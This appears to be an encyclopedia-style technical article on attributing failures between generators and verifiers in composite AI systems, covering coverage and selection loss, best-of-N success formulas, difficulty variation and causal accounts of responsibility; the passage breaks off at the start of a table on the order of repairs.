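# Attributing failures between the generator and the verifier in composite AI systems

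## Generators, verifiers and the ways a system built from them fails

A composite AI system combines several parts, usually including at least one language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a text). One common design pairs a generator, which proposes answers, programs or actions, with a verifier, which accepts, rejects or ranks them. The verifier may be a suite of software tests, a second model or a person. Failure attribution is the attempt to find out which part failed when such a system returns a wrong answer or takes a harmful action. This is difficult because each part can make the other's weaknesses harder to see. A good verifier keeps the generator's mistakes out of the system's output, and a poor verifier has few chances to err when the generator is nearly always right.

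Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, studied whether a small coding model could replace a large one if it had many attempts at each task. The model writes up to 50 programs. The system runs each program on a set of visible tests and, from those that pass them all, returns the one to which the model gave the highest average probability. If none pass, it returns the most probable program anyway. A separate set of tests, used only for grading, provides the ground-truth check of whether the returned program is correct. In this system, the coding model is the generator, and the visible tests and the rule for choosing among the programs that pass together form the verifier.

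On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of programming tasks, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 47.9% of tasks with a single attempt and 67.8% with 50 attempts and the visible tests. At least one of the 50 programs was correct on 76.9% of tasks. So the system generated a correct program but returned a wrong one on 9.1% of tasks, and generated no correct program on 23.1%. When the model had to write its own tests, success dropped to 56.2% with the same generator.

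### Filtering and selection

Emadi (2026), in *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?*, calls a verifier a checker if it accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, and a selector if it picks one from several.

In filtering, the generator produces one output and a checker passes or blocks it. A guard that must approve each payment an AI agent proposes works this way. If the checker accepts a wrong output, the error reaches the user. If it rejects a correct output, the user loses a good answer, and perhaps nobody finds out. When the checker correctly blocks a wrong output, the task is still not done. In an example from *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026), a travel agent program proposes a purchase above its budget and the guard correctly refuses it. The paper still counts the episode as a failure of the agent.

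In selection, the generator produces N candidates and the system returns one. The system fails if no candidate is correct or if the verifier picks a wrong candidate over a correct one. The second failure can leave the user worse off than having no verifier. Hu (2026), in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity*, had a language model choose among five programs per task on LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark. Compared with returning the first program, the model's choices corrected 199 wrong answers and replaced 98 correct answers with wrong ones. Selection by public tests corrected 235 wrong answers and replaced no correct ones with wrong ones.

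A verifier can pass over a correct program for two reasons, which Galanti and colleagues measured separately for tests that the model wrote itself. A correct and an incorrect program may produce identical results on every test, so no rule that uses only those results could tell them apart. Alternatively, the results may differ but the selection rule still chooses an incorrect program. With 500 attempts per task, tests that didn't distinguish between programs lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 18.6 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and selection errors lowered it by 4.3 to 7.7 points.

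A verifier can also reject every candidate, and the system may then abstain. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, counts abstention as a failure. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, instead pick one of the candidates at random, and the coding system above returns the most probable program. A verifier can raise its accuracy on the answers it accepts by rejecting the hard ones, so *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) reports both accuracy on accepted items and the share of all items accepted.

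Some systems also send the verdict back to the generator, which then rewrites its answer. Hu treats this as repair rather than selection because the rewritten answer may not be among the original candidates, and any gain therefore depends on both the generator and the verifier.

### Rates, coverage and a worked example

Two probabilities describe a verifier that gives accept-or-reject verdicts. The true acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a correct candidate. The false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. In the notation of Zhou and colleagues, a generator G turns a problem x into a response r, and a verifier V returns 1 for acceptance or 0 for rejection, so that

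- true acceptance rate = P(V(x, r) = 1 | r is correct)
- false acceptance rate = P(V(x, r) = 1 | r is wrong)

Coverage is the share of tasks on which at least one of the generator's N candidates is correct. Many papers write it as pass@N. An oracle verifier is a hypothetical verifier that always recognises a correct candidate when one exists, so the success rate of a system with one would equal its coverage. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between coverage and actual success the "generation-verification gap". This gap is also called selection loss, and the share of tasks with no correct candidate is called coverage loss.

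The counts below are invented. They describe one system on 100 tasks, first with one output per task and then with five candidates per task.

| Arrangement | What the generator supplied | What the verifier did | Tasks (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Correct output | Accepted it | 54 |
| Filtering | Correct output | Rejected it | 6 |
| Filtering | Wrong output | Accepted it | 10 |
| Filtering | Wrong output | Rejected it | 30 |
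| Selection | At least one correct candidate | Returned a correct one | 70 |
| Selection | At least one correct candidate | Returned a wrong one | 9 |
| Selection | At least one correct candidate | Rejected all five | 1 |
| Selection | No correct candidate | Returned a wrong one | 15 |
| Selection | No correct candidate | Rejected all five | 5 |

Under filtering, the true acceptance rate is 54/60, or 0.90, and the false acceptance rate is 10/40, or 0.25. Users receive 64 outputs, of which 10 are wrong, about one in six. Now suppose a weaker generator is right on only 20 of the 100 tasks and the verifier's two rates stay the same. Users then receive 18 correct outputs and 20 wrong ones, so more than half are wrong even though the verifier is no worse.

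Under selection, coverage is 80% and success is 70%. The coverage loss is 20 tasks and the selection loss is 10, which includes the one task where the verifier rejected a correct candidate along with the rest. (How coverage and the two acceptance rates combine into a success rate takes a formula of its own.)

Counterfactual substitution means replacing one part with a better one, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the outcome changes. Giving the invented system an oracle verifier raises its success under selection from 70 to 80. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports a real substitution of this kind, on school mathematics problems with 32 sampled answers each. A perfect verifier reached 77.2%, exactly the coverage. When the experimenters flipped a random 10% of its verdicts, the result on the same answers fell to 53.1%. When they flipped half, it fell to 21.1%,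 about the same as the model's result without selection.

Now suppose the generator is replaced instead, with one whose five candidates are always correct. A verifier with a true acceptance rate of 0.90 would almost never reject all five, so success would rise from 70 tasks to practically 100. Replacing the verifier gains 10 tasks and replacing the generator gains 30. These gains add up to 40, more than the 30 tasks that failed, because they both include the ten tasks where the verifier passed over a correct candidate, which either replacement would have rescued.

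### Faults outside both parts

These calculations assume that the ground-truth check is correct and that every candidate reached it intact, but neither assumption is safe. In one set of BigCodeBench runs, Galanti and colleagues found that a crude extraction step could pull the wrong block of code out of a model's reply. Better extraction raised the single-attempt score on the same replies from 9.18% to 26.70%. On LiveCodeBench, only about a quarter of that model's replies contained the marked code block that the evaluation software required, and replies without one never passed. On 93 of 175 tasks, none of the 50 attempts had the right format. Those tasks count towards coverage loss, though it is debatable whether the model ignored a convention or the software was too rigid about it.

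The verifier can be wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 software-repair tasks that one of the company's models had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Reviewers found serious defects in the tests or the task description in 59.4% of them. One task's hidden tests import a function by a name that the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Tests can also accept incomplete repairs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* identifies tests in a later benchmark that check so little that such repairs pass, which hides failures that should have been attributed.

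A task that no candidate solves may itself be broken. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says this is the most likely explanation when a frontier model fails all of 100 attempts. An analyst who attributes every such failure to the generator will overstate the coverage loss.

The system's environment also introduces faults, such as a missing software library, a crashed server or a wrongly set permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out the evaluator and the environment before blaming the agent, by rerunning the same candidate with one thing changed to see whether it still fails. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) follows the same order in its scoring, removing infrastructure faults before attributing failed checks.

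### What "blame" can mean

Asking which part is to blame can mean asking what caused a particular failure, what share of all failures each part accounts for, or which part is worth improving. The answers can implicate different parts of the same system.

The question of what caused a failure concerns a single run, and the answer depends on how failure is defined. On 15 of the invented tasks, all five candidates were wrong and the verifier let one through. An oracle verifier would have kept those wrong answers from reaching the user, but the system would have abstained, leaving the tasks unsolved. Under selection, an oracle verifier would eliminate all 24 wrong answers that the system returned, but the system would solve only 10 more tasks. Delivered errors are usually what matter for a safeguard against harmful actions, whereas a benchmark score counts unsolved tasks. Even with the definition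 settled, a failure may have more than one cause, and *Testing Agentic Service Systems* lets reviewers record primary and contributing causes from a list that includes the agent, the environment and the evaluator. Formal theories of causation and responsibility try to make such judgments precise.

The share of failures attributed to each part is calculated over many runs and depends on the counting convention. If failures are divided into coverage loss and selection loss, the invented system's 30 failures split into 20 and 10, respectively. The 10 selection failures depend on the generator as well as the verifier. On BigCodeBench, with the visible tests unchanged, Galanti and colleagues measured a selection loss of 10.9 points for a model with 3 billion parameters and 5.8 points for one with 32 billion. Coverage was almost the same (75.6% and 75.5%). The larger model was right more often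 on each attempt, which presumably left fewer wrong programs for the tests to let through. Nearly half of the loss that this convention would attribute to the verifier therefore disappeared when the generator improved. *When Agents Fail* (2026) similarly concludes that interpreting a failure in a system made of a model and its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, requires examining the particular pairing as well as each component.

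Which part is worth improving depends on the available improvements and their costs. Sometimes the breakdown of failures nearly settles the question. On LiveCodeBench, 57% of tasks in the coding study had no correct candidate even after 500 attempts, so a better verifier could not have solved them with the same programs. In the invented system, the coverage loss is twice the selection loss, but if no generator the team can afford would solve those 20 tasks, and a few more tests would recover half of the other 10, the team should add the tests first. Emadi also distinguishes between showing which component accounts for a change and showing that one way of spending a budget beats another. The comparison between budgets has to use the answer the system returns, include all the costs, and rely only on information that the deployed system will have. An oracle verifier fails the last condition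 because it needs the answer key. The ten tasks it gains are an upper limit on what a better verifier could add with this generator's candidates, and only a trial of an actual verifier can show how much of that gain is achievable.

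## How success depends on coverage and selection

How a system's failures divide into coverage loss and selection loss depends on how many candidates the generator supplies. Iyengar writes the probability of success on a task as a product:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(the system returns a correct candidate, given that one exists)

The first factor is coverage, and the other can be called the selection probability. Failures add up instead of multiplying. With C for coverage and S for success, the failure rate is the coverage loss plus the selection loss:

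1 − S = (1 − C) + (C − S)

When a verifier accepts or rejects candidates one at a time, the selection probability falls as candidates accumulate, because each additional wrong candidate is another chance for a false acceptance. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) simplifies this by using a fixed selection probability in an illustration. The generator is right on 10% of attempts and the selection probability is always 88%, so success levels off at 88% as coverage approaches 100%.

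### A formula for verifiers that accept or reject

Suppose the generator produces N candidates for a task, each correct with probability p. The verifier has a true acceptance rate τ and a false acceptance rate f. The system picks at random among the accepted candidates, and if there are none it abstains, which counts as a failure. Two probabilities describe a single candidate:

- a = τp, the probability that it is correct and the verifier accepts it
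- s = τp + f(1 − p), the probability that the verifier accepts it, whether or not it is correct

The verifier rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − s)^N, so the system returns something with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Whatever it returns is correct with probability a/s, the proportion of accepted candidates that are correct. Multiplying the two gives Iyengar's formula:

S = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

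Iyengar's proof assigns each candidate a random arrival time u between 0 and 1, so choosing the first accepted candidate to arrive is the same as choosing an accepted candidate at random. A candidate arriving at time u is both selected and correct if it is correct and the verifier accepts it (probability a), and if none of the other N − 1 candidates was accepted and arrived earlier (probability (1 − su)^(N−1)). Summing over the N candidates and averaging over arrival times gives the integral of Na(1 − su)^(N−1) from 0 to 1, which equals the formula. The result also applies to a system that draws candidates one at a time and stops at the first acceptance or after N draws.

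Suppose a generator is right on 30% of attempts, a verifier has a true acceptance rate of 0.9 and a false acceptance rate of 0.2, and each task gets five candidates. Then a = 0.27 and s = 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41, so a/s is 0.6585. The verifier rejects all five candidates with probability 0.59^5, or 7.1%, so success is 0.6585 × 0.9285, or 61.1%. Coverage is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83.2%, so the coverage loss is 16.8 points and the selection loss is 22.0 points. The table repeats the calculation for other values of N (differences of 0.1 are due to rounding).

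| Candidates per task | Coverage | Success | Coverage loss | Selection loss | Selection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 70.0 | 3.0 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% | 49.0 | 8.1 | 84.2% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 61.1% | 16.8 | 22.0 | 73.5% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 65.5% | 2.8 | 31.7 | 67.4% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 0.1 | 34.1 | 65.9% |
| No limit | 100% | 65.9% | 0 | 34.1 | 65.9% |

Coverage loss accounts for 96% of the failures with one candidate but only 8% with ten, even though the generator, the verifier and the tasks are the same in every row. A claim that one part causes most of a system's failures therefore means little without the number of candidates.

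A verifier can also lower the success rate. In the top row, returning the only candidate unchecked would succeed 30% of the time. Checking it lowers that to 27% because the verifier sometimes rejects a correct answer and there is no other candidate to return. Iyengar found a larger drop among AI agents repairing software. When the system submitted only repairs that a language model scored at 0.5 or higher, success with one attempt per task fell from 32.5% to 25.1%.

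The formula can also separate the effects of the verifier's two types of error. With five candidates, a verifier that never accepted a wrong candidate would raise the success rate from 61.1% to 79.3%, while one that never rejected a correct candidate would raise it only to 64.4%. False rejections, unlike false acceptances, matter less as N grows, because the generator will probably produce another correct candidate.

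### The ceiling on success

As N grows, (1 − s)^N approaches zero and success approaches a/s. This ceiling is the verifier's precision, the proportion of accepted candidates that are correct. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derived the same expression in *ROC-n-reroll* for a system that keeps drawing until the verifier accepts a candidate. Such a system needs 1/s draws on average, about 2.4 in the example, and allowing it more draws doesn't make its answers more accurate.

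Dividing through by a shows what sets the ceiling:

a/s = 1 / (1 + (f/τ) × (1 − p)/p)

The verifier enters only through the ratio f/τ, and the generator through its odds of being wrong. Halving the false acceptance rate to 0.1 raises the ceiling in the example from 65.9% to 79.4%. Replacing the generator with one that is right half the time raises it to 81.8%, which cuts the long-run selection loss from 34.1 points to 18.2 without touching the verifier. (The calculation assumes that the new generator's wrong answers are no more convincing than the old one's, which experiments with different pairings put in doubt.)

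*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit differently. It treats selection as turning the generator's distribution of answers into a distribution of correct ones, and measures the verifier by Youden's index J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate. If the system's output distribution can differ from the generator's by any amount, the shortfall is (1 − p)(1 − pJ/s). With J = 0.7, the example's shortfall is 0.7 × 0.488, again 34.1 points, so the verifier removes about half of the generator's 70% error rate.

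Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had earlier made the practical case for taking the ceiling seriously, in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They asked whether a weak coding model could match a strong one by resampling until a program passed its unit tests. They used the original tests from two programming benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, and much more thorough versions of those tests as the ground truth. From many programs per task, they estimated how often a program that passed the original tests was correct, which is the accuracy a model could reach with unlimited resampling.

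This figure was lower for weaker models. For some of them it fell below the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no amount of resampling against those tests would have let them match it. In the running example, a generator that is right on 70% of single attempts is more accurate than the 30% generator with its verifier, however many candidates the 30% generator produces.

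Stroebl and colleagues say that weaker models produce more false positives, meaning that a larger share of the programs that pass are wrong. That share is 1 − a/s, not f, and it can rise with a weaker generator even if f stays the same, as in the earlier filtering example.

### Choosing the candidate with the highest score

Many verifiers give each candidate a score, and the system returns the highest-scoring candidate. The ceiling a/s no longer applies in this case. As N grows, the winning score rises towards the top of the scale, and success increasingly depends on what proportion of candidates with scores that high are correct. Iyengar proves that success converges to the limit of this proportion at the top of the scale, if that limit exists.

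The limit can be higher or lower than the ceiling for random choice. In the running example, if a correct candidate were 20 times as likely as a wrong one to receive a near-maximal score, success would approach 89.6%. If both were equally likely to receive such a score, success would approach 30%, the success rate of a single unchecked attempt.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work this out for scores that follow bell curves. Correct candidates have an average score μc and a standard deviation σc, and wrong ones have μw and σw. With many candidates, the spreads matter more than the averages, because the highest score in a large group comes from the far end of its distribution:

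- If correct candidates' scores are more spread out, success approaches 100%.
- If wrong candidates' scores are more spread out, success approaches zero, even if correct candidates score higher on average.
- If the spreads are equal, success approaches 100% when correct candidates have the higher average and zero when wrong ones do.

When correct candidates have the higher average but wrong ones have the wider spread, success first rises with N and then falls. Yano and colleagues estimate that wrong candidates catch up at around

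N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

If the averages are one unit apart and the standard deviations are 1 for correct candidates and 1.5 for wrong ones, N* is about 7. This is only a rough guide to the number of candidates that maximises success. Past that region, coverage keeps rising while success falls, and in the limit selection loss accounts for every failure.

Tests with a few candidates may not reveal which case applies. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy measured up to some budget is generally compatible with both a scoring rule whose accuracy eventually falls to zero and one whose accuracy rises to 100%. Early gains come from discarding the lowest-scored candidates, while later gains depend on the order of the highest-scored ones, and a verifier can be good at one and bad at the other. Accuracy cannot fall to zero if stricter thresholds always improve precision, as they do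 when the curve of true against false acceptance rates has its usual concave shape. Even then, accuracy might stop at its current level or continue to 100%.

Iyengar's comparison of selection rules shows that this happens in practice. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, selecting by a score that combines many weak verifiers gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for accept-or-reject verdicts from language models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same kind of score gave a correct answer about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% for a single verdict per candidate.

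Majority voting returns the most common answer among those sampled. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, point out that more votes only make the system more likely to return the answer the model gives most often. If that answer is wrong but the model sometimes gives the correct one, coverage on the task approaches 100% and success approaches zero as the number of answers grows. With a one-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, the success rate of voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 answers per problem, although coverage had reached 88% by 256 answers.

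### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The success formula assumes that candidates for a given task are independent, so knowing whether one is correct and whether the verifier accepts it doesn't help predict either outcome for the others. Independence in correctness seems reasonable for repeated samples from one model with a fixed prompt and settings. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sessions on MATH-500, each with 256 answers per problem, and found that a problem's success rate barely changed between sessions (correlation of about 0.0007). Iyengar warns that the formula doesn't model dependence between candidates, such as near-duplicates, which may bias its predictions when N is large.

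A more common error is to apply the coverage formula to an average success rate, even though p is the probability of solving a particular task and varies between tasks. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* gives the simplest case, a generator that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 1/2, so the formula predicts coverage of 3/4 at two attempts. Actual coverage is still 1/2, because the second attempt never helps.

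The error is large on real data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved MATH benchmark problems on 27% of attempts on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give a coverage of 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Iyengar calculated a coverage of 61% from the problems' individual solve rates. It is lower because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The average therefore predicts a coverage loss of 4 points, but the actual loss is 39. Bay and Yearick prove that with more than one attempt, the formula overstates coverage whenever difficulty varies. For a given average, spreading the difficulties further apart can only increase the overstatement.

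When tasks differ in difficulty, using the average success rate can also attribute most failures to the wrong component. Suppose the generator in the running example is right on 60% of attempts for half the tasks and never right on the other half. Its average is still 30%, and the verifier's rates and the number of candidates, five, are unchanged. Coverage drops from 83.2% to 49.5%, and success from 61.1% to 43.2%. The coverage loss is now 50.5 points and the selection loss is 6.3. An analyst who assumed a 30% rate on every task would attribute 57% of failures to selection, when the correct figure is 11%.

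The remedy is to apply the formula to each task and then average the results, but that needs an estimate for each task, and small samples bring a bias of their own. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) includes simulations showing that it is biased to estimate a task's solve rate from a sample and put it into 1 − (1 − p)^k. The unbiased method, from earlier work on code generation, takes n attempts of which c were correct and calculates the chance that a random k of them include a correct one:

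1 − (n − c choose k) / (n choose k)

If a system gets one correct answer in ten attempts at a task, the unbiased estimate of its coverage at five attempts is 50%, but putting the observed 10% success rate into the usual formula gives 41%. Using each task's estimated rate in this way underestimates coverage. Using a single rate averaged over tasks overestimates it.

The verifier's acceptance rates also differ between tasks. On GPQA, with 64 candidates per question, Iyengar predicted the gain from using the majority of nine verdicts per candidate instead of one verdict. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using acceptance rates pooled over all questions, and 4.6 points using each question's own rates. The actual gain was 4.8 points.

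Difficulty also explains why Stroebl and colleagues found that limiting the number of attempts can give better results, even though the formula's success rate on any one task never falls as N grows. They awarded 1 point for a correct program and 0 for abstaining, and subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed the tests. With a penalty of 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared, even with computing costs set to zero.

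The system solves easy tasks early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones. Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a model in which every task is either easy or hard. In their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of tasks are easy, and the model is right on 87% of attempts at easy tasks and 13% of attempts at hard ones. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones.

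A program that passes is then correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. Of the programs that pass, 16% are wrong on the first attempt, 42% on the second and 58% on the third. This share rises even though the tests stay the same, because the tasks that reach later attempts are more likely to be hard.

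### Blind spots, too few samples and selection errors

Coverage loss can occur because the generator happened to miss a solution it could have produced, or because it could never have solved the task. More attempts help only in the first case. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in a bound on the error of a system that works through a task in at most L steps.

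At each step, the generator proposes k possible actions. Critics check each action m times, and the system removes any action that a critic rejects. Comparators then vote r times on every remaining pair, and the system takes the action that wins the most pairwise contests. The probability that the system fails satisfies

P(failure) ≤ L × [B + R_k + k² e^(−βm − 2rσ²)]

The terms in the brackets are:

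- **B, the blind spots:** the probability that the generator has no chance at all of proposing a useful action.
- **R_k, too few samples:** the probability that the generator could have proposed a useful action but none of its k proposals is one.
- **k² e^(−βm − 2rσ²), selection errors:** a limit on the probability that a useful action is available and the system takes an unhelpful one. Here β is the lowest probability with which a critic rejects an unhelpful action, and σ is how far a comparator's chance of preferring a useful action over an unhelpful one exceeds one half.

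Both B and R_k refer to the worst step the system could reach. The factor L appears because a mistake at any step can make the whole attempt fail.

More proposals shrink R_k towards zero, and more checking shrinks the selection term, but only a change to the generator can affect B. The selection term grows with k², since every added proposal creates new pairs that the comparator can misjudge. This agrees with the running example, where more candidates reduced the coverage loss but increased the selection loss.

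The bound requires stronger assumptions than the success formula. Its main version assumes that critics never reject a useful action. Repeated checks by critics must also be independent of one another, as must the comparators' votes, although real judges often share errors. The bound is only an upper limit, and it can be very loose. In one of their software-repair experiments, Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured a σ of 0.09. At that value, with eight proposals and no critics, getting the selection term below 1% would take more than 500 independent votes on every pair. With a single vote, the term is about 63, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound helps distinguish the causes of failure and their remedies, but its terms don't measure how much each cause contributes.

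The two versions of the running example nevertheless show the difference between B and R_k. When every task has a 30% solve rate, there are no blind spots, and all 16.8 points of coverage loss come from drawing only five candidates. When the generator can never solve half of the tasks, blind spots cause 50 points of coverage loss, and drawing only five candidates causes about 0.5.

The true solve rates of real tasks are unknown, so a task that the generator failed k times might have a solve rate of zero or just a very low one. Sunkaraneni and colleagues therefore treat the measured coverage loss as an upper limit on the blind spots. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, doubling the number of proposals from 8 to 16 raised their coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%, but a much longer run might still solve some of the remaining tasks. On the MATH problems, where ten attempts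 gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a coverage of 61%, Bay and Yearick report 98% after 10,000 attempts. Most of the apparent blind spots at ten attempts were therefore problems that the model could solve, but very rarely.

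## Dividing responsibility when either part could have prevented the failure

Suppose a generator writes a wrong program, the verifier accepts it, and the program reaches a user. Here, and in the other single failures discussed below, the failure is the delivery of a wrong program, not the unsolved task. Either a correct program or a rejection would have prevented the failure, so each part's mistake is a but-for cause, meaning the failure would not have happened without it.

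### When the but-for test finds no cause

A system might have a second verifier and release any program that at least one of the two accepts. If both accept an incorrect program, neither acceptance is a but-for cause of its release, because the other would have been enough. Both verifiers still failed at their only job. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) illustrates the problem with a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist's match start together, when either would have been enough.

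Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, developed a definition of cause that handles such cases. It starts from a model made of variables and of equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Let G be 1 if the generator's program is wrong, V be 1 if the verifier lets a wrong program through, and F be 1 if a wrong program reaches the user. The equation for F depends on the system:

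- One verifier: F = min(G, V)
- Two verifiers, and one acceptance is enough for release: F = min(G, max(V₁, V₂))
- Two verifiers, and either can block the program: F = min(G, V₁, V₂)

An event X is a cause of an outcome in such a model if it meets three conditions:

- X and the outcome both happened.
- Under some setting of the variables that lie off the path from X to the outcome, called a contingency, changing X removes the outcome. Leaving X as it was must keep the outcome in place, even if only part of the contingency applies or variables on the path return to their actual values.
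- No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

With one verifier, changing G or V alone prevents the failure, so both are causes and no contingency is needed. When there are two verifiers and either one's acceptance is enough for the program to pass, the outcome depends on the first verifier in the contingency where the second rejects the program. The first verifier's acceptance is therefore a cause, and by the same argument so is the second's.

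The case is harder when one part's failure stops another part from acting. Suppose the second verifier sees only the programs that the first rejects, and can overrule the rejection. The first accepts the wrong program. The second would have accepted it too, but never sees it. In Halpern's version, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. Most people would still call Suzy's throw the cause, and not Billy's.

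The definition agrees with them only if the model includes variables for whose rock hit the bottle. Without those variables, the two throws are interchangeable, and the definition counts both as causes. Similarly, unless a log records which verifier's verdict released the program, nobody can tell which verifier caused the failure and which would have caused it if the other had not.

Legal scholars use a rival test called NESS, which counts an event as a cause if it is a necessary element of some set of actual events that was sufficient for the outcome. When both verifiers accept a wrong program, the test correctly counts each acceptance as a cause, because the wrong program and either acceptance are sufficient for a release. Halpern objects that the test lacks a definition of "sufficient". On a natural reading, a wrong program and a second verifier disposed to accept it are also sufficient,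 even if that verifier never saw the program.

### Degrees of responsibility

Under the Halpern–Pearl definition, something either is a cause or isn't. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility. If k is the smallest number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on X, then X's degree is 1/(k + 1). Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0. When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each vote for the winner has a degree of 1, because changing it would change the result. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each vote has a degree of 1/6.

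With one generator and one verifier, each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees don't add up to a fixed total, so they aren't percentages of the blame. If there are two verifiers and either one's acceptance is enough to release the program, the generator has a degree of 1 and each verifier has a degree of 1/2. If both must accept it, all three parts have a degree of 1. Adding a second verifier therefore reduces the first verifier's responsibility only when one acceptance is enough.

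Larger panels, such as Iyengar's majority of nine verdicts, produce odder results. If all nine accept a wrong answer, four would have to change their verdicts before any one of the others could change the outcome, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/5. If only five accept it, each of those five has a degree of 1. Members of the unanimous panel are therefore less responsible, even though their panel performed worse. An analyst who models the panel as a single verifier would give it a degree of 1. Halpern considers it a strength of the approach that it turns such disagreements about responsibility into disagreements about the model, which people can debate openly.

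The measure is also useful when nothing goes wrong. Chockler and Halpern suggest using low degrees of responsibility as a sign of fault tolerance. Suppose either of two verifiers can block a program. If both reject a wrong one, each has a degree of 1/2 for stopping it, and the system would still have blocked it if one of them had accepted it. If only one rejects it, that verifier has a degree of 1, and one more mistake would have let the program through.

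Halpern calls the formula "naive" and describes alternatives. Responsibility could halve with each required change, giving 1/2^k, or some variables could carry more weight than others. He cites experiments in which people assigned responsibility roughly as the formula does, and later ones in which they also considered how many ways there were to make an event decisive.

### Blame and what was known

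Chockler and Halpern define an action's degree of blame as its expected degree of responsibility, calculated from the probabilities that the agent assigned to the possible situations before acting. Their example is a doctor whose drug kills a patient with high blood pressure. The treatment may have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the degree of blame is 0 if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous. A lawyer could reply that the doctor should have known, in which case the same formula applies to what a properly informed doctor would have believed.

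In the running example, 30% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 20% of the wrong ones, so 14 in 41 accepted candidates are wrong. A team that knows this and releases a single accepted candidate has a degree of blame of 0.34 for delivering a wrong one. If the team believed that the verifier never accepted wrong candidates, its degree of blame is 0. Measuring the verifier on a few hundred labelled cases would have corrected that belief, so the team's degree of blame is still 0.34 when judged by what it should have known.

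Suppose a second verifier also accepts 20% of wrong candidates, independently of the first. If it can block the release, the team's acceptance does harm only when the candidate is wrong and the second verifier also accepts it. The degree of blame drops to 0.34 × 0.2, or 0.07. If one acceptance is enough for release, the team's acceptance of a wrong candidate has a degree of responsibility of 1 when the second verifier rejects the candidate and 1/2 when it accepts. The degree of blame then falls only slightly, to 0.34 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.31.

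A blocking verifier makes a careless acceptance much less blameworthy before the outcome is known, but the acceptance still has a degree of responsibility of 1 if the failure happens. The calculation relies on the verifiers' errors being independent. If the second verifier always misses what the first misses, and the team should have known this, the degree of blame returns to 0.34.

### Norms and specifications

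So far, a wrong program and a wrong acceptance have counted equally. In practice, people tend to blame whatever departed from what normally happens or should happen. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock add this to the definition by ranking possible situations by how normal they are. To show that X is a cause, we can then use only alternative situations that are at least as normal as the actual one.

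Suppose a system has one generator and one verifier, and the verifier's specification requires it to reject any program that fails a visible test, but it accepts one that fails. Following its specification would have been more normal than what happened, so the acceptance is a cause. The generator is wrong on 70% of attempts, so if normality is judged by frequency, getting this task right would have been less normal than what happened, and the generator's mistake no longer counts as a cause.

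In other cases, it is the generator that departed from the norm instead. This happens if it ignored an explicit instruction and the verifier ran every test it was supposed to run, but none covered the fault. In Halpern's legal parallel, a seat belt weaker than the legal standard can count as a cause of a death in a crash. If the belt met the standard but broke under extreme force, the circumstances of the crash are the legal cause instead.

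Norms can conflict. A wrong program is normal for this generator if "normal" means frequent, but abnormal if the specification requires correct programs. Halpern concedes that a modeller who can choose the normality ranking freely can make any causal claim false. A specification written before the failure limits that freedom, but not by much if it only requires the verifier to reject bad programs, because any wrong acceptance violates that requirement.

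### The order of repairs

Over many tasks, the gains from perfecting the generator and the verifier overlap, as they did in the invented system with 100 tasks. With five candidates per task, the running example fails on 38.9% of tasks. A perfect verifier would reduce that rate by 22.0 percentage points, and a perfect generator would eliminate nearly all failures.

Making the repairs one after the other removes the overlap, but the result depends on the order.

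| Order of repair | Points credited to the generator | Points credited to the verifier |
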